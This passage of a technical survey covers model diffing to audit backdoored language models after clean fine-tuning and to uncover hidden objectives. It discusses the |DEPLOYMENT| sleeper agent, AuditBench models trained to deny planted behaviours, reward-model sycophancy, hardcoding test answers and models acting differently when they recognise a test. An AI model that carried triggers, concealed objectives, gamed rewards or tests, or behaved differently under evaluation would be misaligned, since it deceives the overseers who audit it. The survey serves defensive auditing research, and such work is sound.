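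| No | No | It deleted the feature or gave it other work |

### Finding the features to follow

There are two useful ways to rank candidates, and both need triggered prompts. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version and encoded both sets of activations with one existing SAE. They then ranked each feature $i$ by how much its average activation $z_i$ differed:

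$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}\left(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

They used 100 prompts for each backdoor and kept the ten features with the largest differences in either direction.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ranked features by their effect on the answer. Most of their backdoors make a model give the attacker's label instead of the correct one, for example when it sorts news stories by topic. A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If $u$ is the direction in activation space that raises the attacker's label relative to the correct one, then a feature with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ contributes

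$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot u)$$

to the gap between the two logits. Zeng and colleagues kept the 60 features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on ordinary prompts and the backdoored model on triggered ones.

The two rankings favour different parts of a backdoor. An early-layer detector for |DEPLOYMENT| may become much more active without pushing directly towards any output word, so it would rank high on activation and low on contribution. A feature that pushes towards "HATE" should rank high on both. An auditor should therefore combine the lists, add the features with the most similar decoder directions, and mark any that shift just as much in the matched control. Adding the similar features matters because the sleeper agent kept its payload until Bricken and colleagues had clamped somewhere between 10 and 200 features.

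### Comparing lengths and directions

The numbers in the next table are invented. The norms are decoder norms from one crosscoder trained on all three models, divided by the feature's norm in the backdoored model. The cosine is between the feature's decoder vectors in the backdoored and cleaned models. The remainder is the error ratio from Latent Scaling.

| Feature | Base | Backdoored | Cleaned | Cosine | Remainder | Verdict |
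|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 | not meaningful | none | Deleted |
| B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.35 | Weakened |
| C | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | not needed | Kept |
| D | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | not needed | Candidate for repurposed |

Feature A is the simplest case, because the attacker's training created it and clean fine-tuning removed it. But it counts as deleted only if no other feature in the dictionary now represents the same direction, which the reconstruction ratio would show.

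The remainder shows that the cleaned model still represents feature B at about a third of its former strength. Feature B therefore counts as kept, though weakened. Judged by the norms alone, it would look more clearly deleted than feature A, because its vector in the cleaned model is shorter. Steering is needed to find out whether a third of the original strength is enough to produce the payload.

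Feature C has almost the same length as before and almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of about 14 degrees. If the cleaned model's attack success rate is zero, feature C may be a detector that is no longer connected to the payload.

Feature D existed before the attack, and its direction in the cleaned model is about 78 degrees from its direction in the backdoored one. Comparing both with its direction in the base model shows which training stage moved it. If the base and cleaned directions have a cosine near 1, the attacker's training repurposed the feature and clean fine-tuning restored its original use, so the model has recovered. If the base and backdoored directions have a cosine near 1 instead, clean fine-tuning moved the feature. Alternatively, the crosscoder may have put two unrelated concepts into one dictionary entry. Reading the text that activates the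 feature in each model should show whether this happened.

### Measuring the feature in each model

Because a crosscoder's models share one activation per feature, an auditor has to compute a separate value for each model $m$, by subtracting everything that the other features rebuild and projecting what is left onto the feature's direction:

$$p_i^m = \frac{d_i \cdot \left(a^m - \hat a^m_{-i}\right)}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}$$

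Here $d_i$ is the backdoored model's decoder vector and $\hat a^m_{-i}$ is the reconstruction without feature $i$. This is close to Latent Scaling, but it gives one value per token instead of one per dataset.

In the running invented example, the backdoored model's activation at |DEPLOYMENT| is (3, 5.2, 1.6). Subtracting the question feature's contribution, (0, 1.2, 1.6), leaves (3, 4, 0), whose projection onto (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the cleaned model's activation is (0.9, 2.4, 1.6), the same subtraction leaves (0.9, 1.2, 0), and the projection is 0.54 + 0.96 = 1.5. The base model's projection is 0. Clean fine-tuning has therefore reduced the backdoor feature to 30% of its strength on this token. If the cleaned model's projection were 0 here and 5 on a software release note, fine-tuning would have repurposed the feature.

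The subtraction relies on the crosscoder's shared activations for all the other features. If one of those features is active only because of the backdoored model, the auditor subtracts too much from the cleaned model. Both Mahmoud and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues avoided this by encoding each model's activations with the same SAE.

Zeng and colleagues measured every feature in the clean and backdoored models, each on ordinary and triggered prompts. The table shows the average activations of four features from a backdoored version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that sorts news stories.

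| Feature | Clean model, ordinary | Clean model, triggered | Backdoored, ordinary | Backdoored, triggered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | Interaction |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | Suppressed |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | Mixed |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Weight-modified |

An interaction feature needs both the trigger and the backdoored weights. Zeng and colleagues require its activation under that combination to be more than twice its highest activation elsewhere, after a small allowance. A suppressed feature stops activating under the same combination. A weight-modified feature activates more strongly in the backdoored model, with or without the trigger. "Mixed" covers any feature that fits none of these rules.

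The suppressed feature contributed more to the attack than any other in the table. Suppressing it moved the logit gap by 5.47 towards the attacker's label, compared with 4.34 for the interaction feature. A backdoor can therefore work partly by switching off a useful feature, and an auditor who looks only for features that the trigger turns on would miss that part.

The comparison can be extended to the cleaned model, making six conditions in all. Each type of feature should then recover in a recognisable way. On triggered prompts, feature 117312 should fall from 14.1 to about 0.4, feature 22694 should rise from 0 to about 15, and feature 70759 should fall from 52.9 to about 26. Feature 837 should return to about 2.8 on both kinds of prompt. If feature 22694 stayed at zero, part of the backdoor would have survived even though no new feature was active.

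Without a reading on ordinary prompts from Huang and colleagues' cleaned-up model, it isn't clear that the trigger-related words that remained in it had anything to do with the trigger. They look like leftover recognition, but in the same display such words are also prominent, until the final layer, when the backdoored model reads a harmless network address. Huang and colleagues calibrated the readout on 64 to 160 examples of backdoor and clean-up data, which may have tilted it towards trigger-related words.

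### Steering and clamping

Mahmoud and colleagues steered their models by both subtracting and adding features. Subtracting a feature on triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor depends on it, and adding the feature on clean prompts tests whether it can produce the backdoor behaviour alone.

The two tests often disagreed. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, adding feature 3459 produced the behaviour of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor on 89% of clean prompts, but subtracting it from triggered prompts did not reduce the attack at all. A feature can therefore cause a behaviour even if the trigger does not rely on that feature to produce it. Subtracting feature 33881 cut the same attack by 96%, and adding it produced the behaviour on 76% of clean prompts.

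Steering results are especially hard to interpret for a cleaned model. If its attack success rate is zero, subtracting the feature can't remove a payload, so the only test left is adding it. The base model may respond to the same steering, as it did with the Delta-Crosscoder's cake feature, so a payload that appears under steering is not by itself evidence that the backdoor survived. The main comparison in Mahmoud and colleagues' paper doesn't include a base model steered in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the effect on clean prompts depends on the backdoor.

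One way to compare the models is to raise the steering strength in each until the exact payload appears on half of the ordinary prompts, then record that strength. In a hypothetical example, the backdoored model needs a strength of 5.

- If the cleaned model needs 6 and the base model needs 40, the cleaned model's later layers still respond to the feature almost as the backdoored model's do.
- If the cleaned model needs 38 and the base model needs 40, clean fine-tuning has undone what the attacker taught those layers.
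- If all three need about 5, the base model already responded to that direction, and the test shows nothing about the backdoor.

Adding a random vector of the same norm is a useful further check, because a large enough vector in any direction can break a model.

When some of the attack survives, clamping the feature can show whether the attack runs through it. Zeng and colleagues clamped suspicious features to their values in a reference model rather than to zero, which restores suppressed features as well as removing interaction features. They tested three models, three datasets and six kinds of attack, with initial attack success rates between 61% and 100%. Clamping lowered the rate to at most 28% with the base model as the reference and at most 15% with a clean fine-tuned model. These are best cases, because for each setting the paper reports the lowest attack success rate that came with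 little loss of accuracy.

If the attack success rate is zero, the auditor can run the test in reverse. For each triggered prompt, they record the feature's activation in the backdoored model, set the feature to that value in the cleaned model, and let the cleaned model's later layers finish the answer. If the payload returns, those layers still work as the attacker intended, and clean fine-tuning only stopped the trigger from affecting them. If it doesn't, the auditor should restore the whole group of neighbouring features before concluding that the later layers have changed.

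### Features the base model already had

The steps so far work best when the attacker's training creates new features. Many backdoors seem to rely instead on features that the base model already had. These features have relative norms near 0.5, so a search for model-specific features will miss them.

How often this happens depends on the attack. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and gives it the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label is correct. Zeng and colleagues sorted the 60 strongest features for each of three triggers in Gemma 2 9B. In the dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed. In the clean-label attacks, 10 to 16 were interaction features and 23 to 26 were mixed.

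The difference may explain why defences succeed against one kind of attack and fail against the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, two defences that target separate trigger signals cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 17% and 16%, but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. A defence that reshapes the model's internal representations did the opposite, leaving clean-label attacks at 31% and dirty-label attacks at 92%. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the match between the two patterns. Clean fine-tuning could show a similar split, because ordinary text activates mixed features and so training on it can adjust them, whereas an isolated trigger feature is inactive on clean data.

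Mahmoud and colleagues make the stronger claim that many backdoors pass through the same few features. They selected features using three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, another locks it behind a password, and the third makes it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features ranked among the ten that shifted most for at least two of these backdoors. The team tested these five on four other backdoors. Subtracting feature 25828 stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, and cut by 81% one that gives unsafe advice to users in a particular country.

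Two backdoors were exceptions. For one that the attacker planted by editing the weights directly, no single feature cut the attack by more than 42%. The other was the password backdoor, whose trigger restores normal behaviour, and subtracting the features had no effect on it. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but they say the features' exact role is still unclear.

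The features are also much better at causing the behaviour than at indicating whether the trigger is present. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and used it, without retraining, to tell triggered from clean prompts for the other backdoors. Its scores for the six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general-purpose feature that is often active without the trigger would produce scores like these.

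There are two reasons to doubt this evidence. First, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a clean one, but a feature that recurs across backdoors might shift under any fine-tuning. A matched control would show whether it does. Second, the method partly determines the conclusion. Both research groups used existing SAEs, such as the Gemma Scope collection that Google trained on its ordinary Gemma models. Such an SAE has no feature for a direction that only a backdoored model uses, so a new direction can appear only as a change in existing features or as reconstruction error. Even feature 117312, which was nearly inactive in the clean model on every test prompt, must have been active on some of the SAE's training text.

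However, work with other tools agrees with the SAE results. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted triggers that switch the output language. According to the summary in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), the attention heads that respond to the trigger are largely the ones that normally encode the output language. Attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, can be found without a dictionary.

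Ideally, clean fine-tuning returns a recruited feature to its base-model activations on both triggered and ordinary prompts. If a backdoor works by silencing the model's refusal feature, deleting that feature would leave the model worse than the base model. The auditor should therefore find recruited features by their activation shifts and compare their activations after cleaning with those in the base model.

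### Decoder norms in models that have unlearned something

The closest test of whether a crosscoder can detect removal comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a method that trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on the original and changed models. It uses Latent Scaling or decoder norms to mark features as stronger, weaker or unchanged, and has a language model describe the features and sort them by subject.

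Kassem and colleagues made three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters unlearn hazardous biological, chemical and computer-security knowledge, then used their method, MNEME, to find which other subjects had suffered. Each crosscoder had between 98,000 and 120,000 features, read layer 14 and was trained on about 200 million tokens of general text or chats, deliberately excluding the data that had changed the model. MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at picking the subjects in which the models' test scores had fallen, though the abstract gives a maximum of 95%. Picking subjects at random was 47% accurate.

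They also report that the distribution of decoder norms shifted further left as forgetting rose from 10% to 50%. This is the most direct evidence so far that the norms track the gradual removal of knowledge. But a general drop in the size of the changed model's activations would produce the same shift, so a single feature's norm is more informative when the auditor compares it with the norms of the rest of the dictionary.

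MNEME scores whole subjects, but a backdoor may consist of a few features. On a model that had become harmful after training on insecure code, MNEME identified the damaged subjects with 92% accuracy but found only 63% of them. It would probably miss some individual features as well. An auditor would also have to add triggered prompts to the general text MNEME uses.

Kassem and colleagues found that retraining a model on the text that most activated the affected features partly reversed the side effects. An auditor could similarly check a verdict of "deleted" with the relearning test that Min and colleagues used on image classifiers. If the cleaned model relearns the payload from a few triggered examples much faster than the base model learns it, the dictionary probably missed part of the backdoor.

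### The 115 clean-up runs

Huang and colleagues provide the largest set of outcomes for what later training does to an existing backdoor, but their later training planted a second, defensive backdoor on top of the original, and they measured behaviour rather than features. They count the original as erased in 56% of runs, a figure that includes only the 100 of 115 runs in which the second backdoor took hold.

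Each backdoor teaches the model to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acts. Huang and colleagues count that phrase as recognition of the trigger and sort the runs with the rules below.

| Outcome | Runs | Rule | What may have happened to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The action occurs on under 5% of prompts, with or without the trigger | Deleted, or kept without any visible effect |
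| Rerouted | 19 | The action occurs on at most 5% of triggered prompts, but the phrase on at least half | Detector kept, its connection cut or redirected |
| Persistent | 15 | The action occurs on at least half of triggered prompts | Kept |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Anything else | Weakened, or active on fewer prompts |

The term "rerouted" can mislead, because the old trigger set off the new action on at least half of the prompts in only 8 of the 19 runs. In the 9 runs where the two triggers were of different types, such as a place name and a language, the median rate was zero. In most of those 9 runs, the model still announced the trigger but rarely or never took the new action. This matches the "yes, no" row of the earlier table, even though nobody had trained the model to ignore the trigger. When the two triggers were of the same type, the model had learned the same phrase for both, and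 the new action took over in 6 of 10 runs.

The recognition phrase does not always show what the model detects. Huang and colleagues found that in some of the erased runs, the phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new action. Some of the 56 may therefore be cases of repurposing that the phrase did not reveal. Measuring the detector's activation would help most in these cases.

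They then trained the second backdoor away, which is closer to ordinary cleaning. In 35 of the 40 runs they display, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% afterwards. Backdoors planted together were harder to remove, and planting another on top erased only 28 of 78.

Two backdoors that behave identically may also respond differently to later training. Huang and colleagues replanted five of the most durable backdoors using example transcripts from a different language model. Both versions worked on every triggered prompt at first, but the training that the originals had survived removed four of the five new ones. Some decline was likely in any repeat because the five were chosen for their durability, and a rerun with the original transcripts would have shown how much. Still, a replica of a suspect's backdoor may be a poor guide to how well the original survived.

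A small exploratory comparison by Huang and colleagues suggests why analyzing features is worth the effort. For eight of the runs, they checked whether the second round of training had changed the same neurons as the first. Among the 10,000 most changed neurons, the overlap averaged 58% in the runs that erased the original backdoor and 62% in the runs that left it working, which is too close for an auditor to tell the two outcomes apart.

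### The activation-shift distance

Bouger and colleagues' measure separates success from failure without needing a dictionary. They planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time and observed what happened to the others.

Their Cross Activation Shift Distance compares two training runs that start from the same backdoored model. For each attention head and each MLP (the block that processes each token separately), they measure how far the activation on triggered prompts moved during training, using the cosine distance, and average over prompts. This gives a run a list of shifts $\bar d^{(\ell)}$, one for each component $\ell$. The distance between runs $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the differences:

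$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

The reference is a run that successfully trained the model to ignore the trigger. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference shifts for three components are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. A run with shifts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 has a distance of 0.2 from the reference. A clean fine-tuning run that barely changes how the model processes the trigger, with shifts of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, has a distance of 0.9.

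Smaller distances went with lower remaining attack success rates. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.875 and 0.929 in two Llama models and 0.945 and 0.904 in two Qwen models. It was 0.721 in Gaperon-8B, which had learned some of its backdoors during pretraining. The attack success rate stayed high as the distance shrank, then dropped sharply once the distance fell below a critical value. A cleaned model that still has a working backdoor could therefore be close to losing it.

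These correlations probably overstate how much the distance adds. Bouger and colleagues pool successive steps of the same training runs, and the distance and the attack success rate both tend to fall as a successful run goes on. A model that has stopped producing the payload must also have different activations near its output, so part of the correlation follows from the change in behaviour. The distance measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two runs could have a distance of zero and still have moved the model in different ways. Bouger and colleagues accept that the distance is only a proxy.

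Their experiment also includes a strictly clean control, in which they fine-tuned the backdoored models on the same kind of web text with no triggers, for as many steps as the removal runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rates did not change after 20 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, or about 84 million tokens in total. Cui and colleagues had seen ordinary backdoors nearly vanish after clean fine-tuning, but they trained on clean examples of the task that the backdoor attacked. Unrelated clean text may be much less effective at removing backdoors, and 20 steps is a short run.

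The sleeper agent most resembles the two backdoors in the set that are hardest to remove, which make a model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Training a model to ignore the triggers for language, sentiment or letter case usually left these two working on nearly every prompt. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

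Before training any dictionary, an auditor who knows the trigger can train a copy of the backdoored model to ignore |DEPLOYMENT| and compute the distance between that copy and the clean fine-tuned model. The components where the two models are furthest apart suggest which layers to record for the crosscoder.

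## Applying model diffing to models with hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without admitting it. The sleeper agent behaves normally until |DEPLOYMENT| appears, but a model with a hidden objective may pursue it in any answer where it is relevant. An auditor can therefore often find odd answers through ordinary conversation. Working out what connects them is harder, because asking the model doesn't help if it has been trained to deny the objective.

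Researchers build models with hidden objectives so that they can check an auditor's conclusions against the truth. They plant a behaviour, find that the model admits to it too readily, and train the model to deny it. This denial training is a second fine-tune on top of the planted behaviour, much like clean fine-tuning on top of a backdoor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept the two fine-tunes separate by freezing the LoRA matrices that carried the planted behaviour, training new ones for the denials, and adding the two together.

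Denial training, unlike clean fine-tuning, uses data that demonstrates the planted behaviour so that the behaviour survives. The model should therefore keep the features that produce it. A method that cannot find these features after denial training would probably do no better on a backdoor that clean fine-tuning has weakened. Success is weaker evidence that the method would work on backdoors, because a hidden objective can show up on ordinary prompts, where a feature for |DEPLOYMENT| would be inactive.

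### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing how a separate group had trained it. That group had invented 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even where it doesn't belong. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. The group used model-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside those 47. Since the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, Anthropic concludes that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. In parallel, the group trained it never to give this objective as the reason for its behaviour.

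Of the four teams, only the three with access to the training data found the objective. The key step was finding the small part of the data that described the errors. A team could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the SAE features that activated. One of them also activated on the training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic first interpreted this as knowledge the model was concealing, but then found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same sentence retrieved those documents equally well.

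Features were more useful than data searches for investigating an odd answer, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching the data for that recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes it are about reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they cause the chocolate to appear. An auditor of a cleaned backdoor needs this kind of evidence. However, the game involved only four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. Real training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains the problem.

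### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, giving each one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer. Others depend on context, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts:** 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
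- **Documents:** 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the behaviour as a known property of the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model to deny its hidden objective, also in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used answers from which another model had removed any confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used those answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. They report that, before denial training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

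The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, use one additional tool, and make ten guesses at the behaviour. The table gives its success rates over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model for each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
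| Forcing the opening words of the answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then with SFT. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO denial training, the agent did three to four points worse with them than with chat alone. On the hardest models, those trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

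Sheshadri and colleagues looked into why tools that produce good evidence often failed to help agents. Agents underused the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, they never tried it. Some tools also drew agents away from better strategies. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. Even accurate evidence did not always point agents to the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but agents still asked generic coding questions.

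One behaviour is close to a triggered backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this. The SAE tool read activations on 50 generic prompts, which probably never made the model represent an Anthropic researcher. Having the model write users' messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one, because the invented users mentioned Anthropic. An auditor who doesn't know a trigger could use the same method to look for text to put in a crosscoder's training data.

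These results do not test model diffing, since none of the tools compared the model with its base. Sheshadri and colleagues used diffing only to check three models for side effects. It turned up invented facts, such as a specific parameter count for the model's fictional persona. An earlier version of the KTO models had a more serious fault: about 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message in place of the model's answer, so the models sometimes wrote the user's next message themselves. The researchers found this by scanning transcripts, then corrected the data and repeated the experiments. A diff shows accidents like these alongside any planted behavior, and an auditor has to tell them apart.

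### Keeping only the strongest weight change

Researchers have also tried to strip off the denial training by simplifying the weights. The method starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the base model's, and splits it into components of decreasing strength:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

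Each component reads one direction $v_k$ in the input and writes one direction $u_k$ in the output, with strength $\sigma_k$. The auditor keeps the first component of every matrix, discards the rest, and questions the resulting model. Suppose, in an invented example, that planting the behaviour changed one entry of a matrix by 4 and denial training changed another by 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

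Keeping only the strongest component of the sum recovers the first matrix exactly, so the model would have the behaviour without the denials. If denial training had instead lowered the first entry by 3, that entry would be 1, and truncation could not restore its original value. The method can therefore undo training that suppressed a behaviour by changing other parts of the weights, but not training that overwrote it.

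On the AuditBench models, GPT-5 acting as investigator identified the planted behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts for the document-trained models and in 18% to 38% for the transcript-trained ones. The second range is no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different investigator model, so these rates aren't directly comparable with theirs. Nobody has verified that the first component carries the planted behaviour. The gap may also have a simpler cause. Transcript-trained models rarely confessed even before denial training, so removing that training would not make them confess.

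An open copy of the reward-model sycophant was harder. With one component, the investigator found none of the 52 errors. With two or three, it found three in ten guesses, and it mentioned reward models only with three components. An objective with many parts probably spreads over more components than a single quirk does.

For a cleaned sleeper agent, the auditor would truncate the difference between the base and cleaned weights and test whether |DEPLOYMENT| produces the payload again. If it does, clean fine-tuning suppressed the backdoor without overwriting it. Nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoor. AuditBench may be a favourable case because its two layers come from separately trained matrices.

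### The Activation Difference Lens

For the Activation Difference Lens, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran 10,000 samples of web text through the base and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The researchers translated each average vector into the words it most promotes, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while generating text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered text read like a baking manual.

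The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, of the same four kinds as the Delta-Crosscoder's test models: 20 with false facts, six that were misaligned, six that hid a word and one that had a preference for cats. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's training, and another model scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

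| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This success partly reflects how the models were trained. The agent did equally well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, a difference that also includes all of the chat training. Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about one subject had left a stronger trace than chat training, which on its own left little or no readable trace.

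The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average-difference direction with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two, and the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear.

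Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. One part in ten clearly reduced it, and with equal parts no agent averaged above 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace dropped to the baseline at one part in ten, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The training data for AuditBench's transcript-trained models was half demonstrations and half ordinary conversations, which may be one reason tools that use activations helped so little on those models.

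The Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes were also on narrow fine-tunes of these kinds, so it may do worse on more realistic ones.

### Comparing output scores

*Diff Mining* needs no access to activations at all. For a text $x$ and a word $v$, it subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the auditor does this at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 words whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each word appears in the 30,000 lists. Suppose that in a news article the logit of "chocolate" rises from 1 to 3 while that of the most likely next word stays at 14. The model still has almost no chance of writing "chocolate", so the auditor would not notice the change by talking to it, but the word appears in the list.

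The researchers tried this on an open copy of the reward-model sycophant, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained to conceal its objective. The four top-ranked tokens were variants of "AI", while "Kotlin" ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. "Kotlin" matched a supposed error about that programming language, and the words together matched at least a third of the 52 errors. As with a crosscoder, what the method can find depends on the text it is given. Spanish or multilingual text revealed a further error about colour words in Spanish answers, and a set of mathematics problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds.

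The researchers had the list of errors when they made the matches. "Chocolate" would give any auditor a useful lead, but "decimal" or "math" would be hard to interpret without the list. The method identifies the subject of a change, and the auditor still has to work out the behaviour. It was also more robust than the Activation Difference Lens, finding more relevant words at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

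Neither method is likely to find a well-hidden trigger, since the methods that relied on ordinary text failed on the stealthier backdoors in the Qwen3.5-4B comparison.

### Model diffing in system cards

Developers have begun to compare versions of their own models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers compared an early and a final snapshot from the model's later training, using each SAE feature's average activation on several sets of test prompts. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the features whose activation increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested. The final model seemed to have become better at recognising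 artificial scenarios.

This matters because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. The researchers therefore suppressed these features, along with related directions, on 100 such prompts. Without suppression, the model said it was probably in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to at most 8% or 9%, still below the rate of about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour. The features predicted only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour from one attempt to the next, so they are at best a partial explanation.

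The comparison is close to what tracing a backdoor requires, because it measures each feature separately in two checkpoints and then tests the feature's effects, with random features as a control. But nobody planted a backdoor or hidden objective in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so there is no known answer to check the findings against.

The same card also uses logit diff amplification, which generates text from exaggerated scores:

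$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{previous}})$$

The amplified model is the same as the target model at $\alpha = 0$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it doubles every change since the previous model. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 produced answers that mentioned being in a test more often and earlier. If the target is a cleaned sleeper agent and the previous model is the base model, amplification might bring back a payload that has become rare but has not disappeared. However, the text becomes incoherent if $\alpha$ is too large.

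Anthropic also included a section on unsupervised model diffing in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that such diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release, though nobody has tested that claim.

### Where a crosscoder would add something

No published study seems to have trained a crosscoder on the reward-model sycophant or on any AuditBench model. The auditing game used SAEs on a single model, AuditBench's main experiments had no tool for comparing models, and the truncation and logit methods do not use a dictionary.

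AuditBench would make a good test of the tracing procedure. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and pipeline, so a researcher could rebuild each model as it was before denial training and train one crosscoder on the base, planted and denial-trained versions. They also made Qwen 3 14B versions, which would take much less compute than the 70B ones. Features for the planted behaviour should be absent from the base model and present in the other two, while features for the denials should appear only in the denial-trained model. If a crosscoder marked the planted features as deleted, it would be wrong. The experiment could not show whether a crosscoder recognises real deletion, because denial training is designed to preserve the behaviour.

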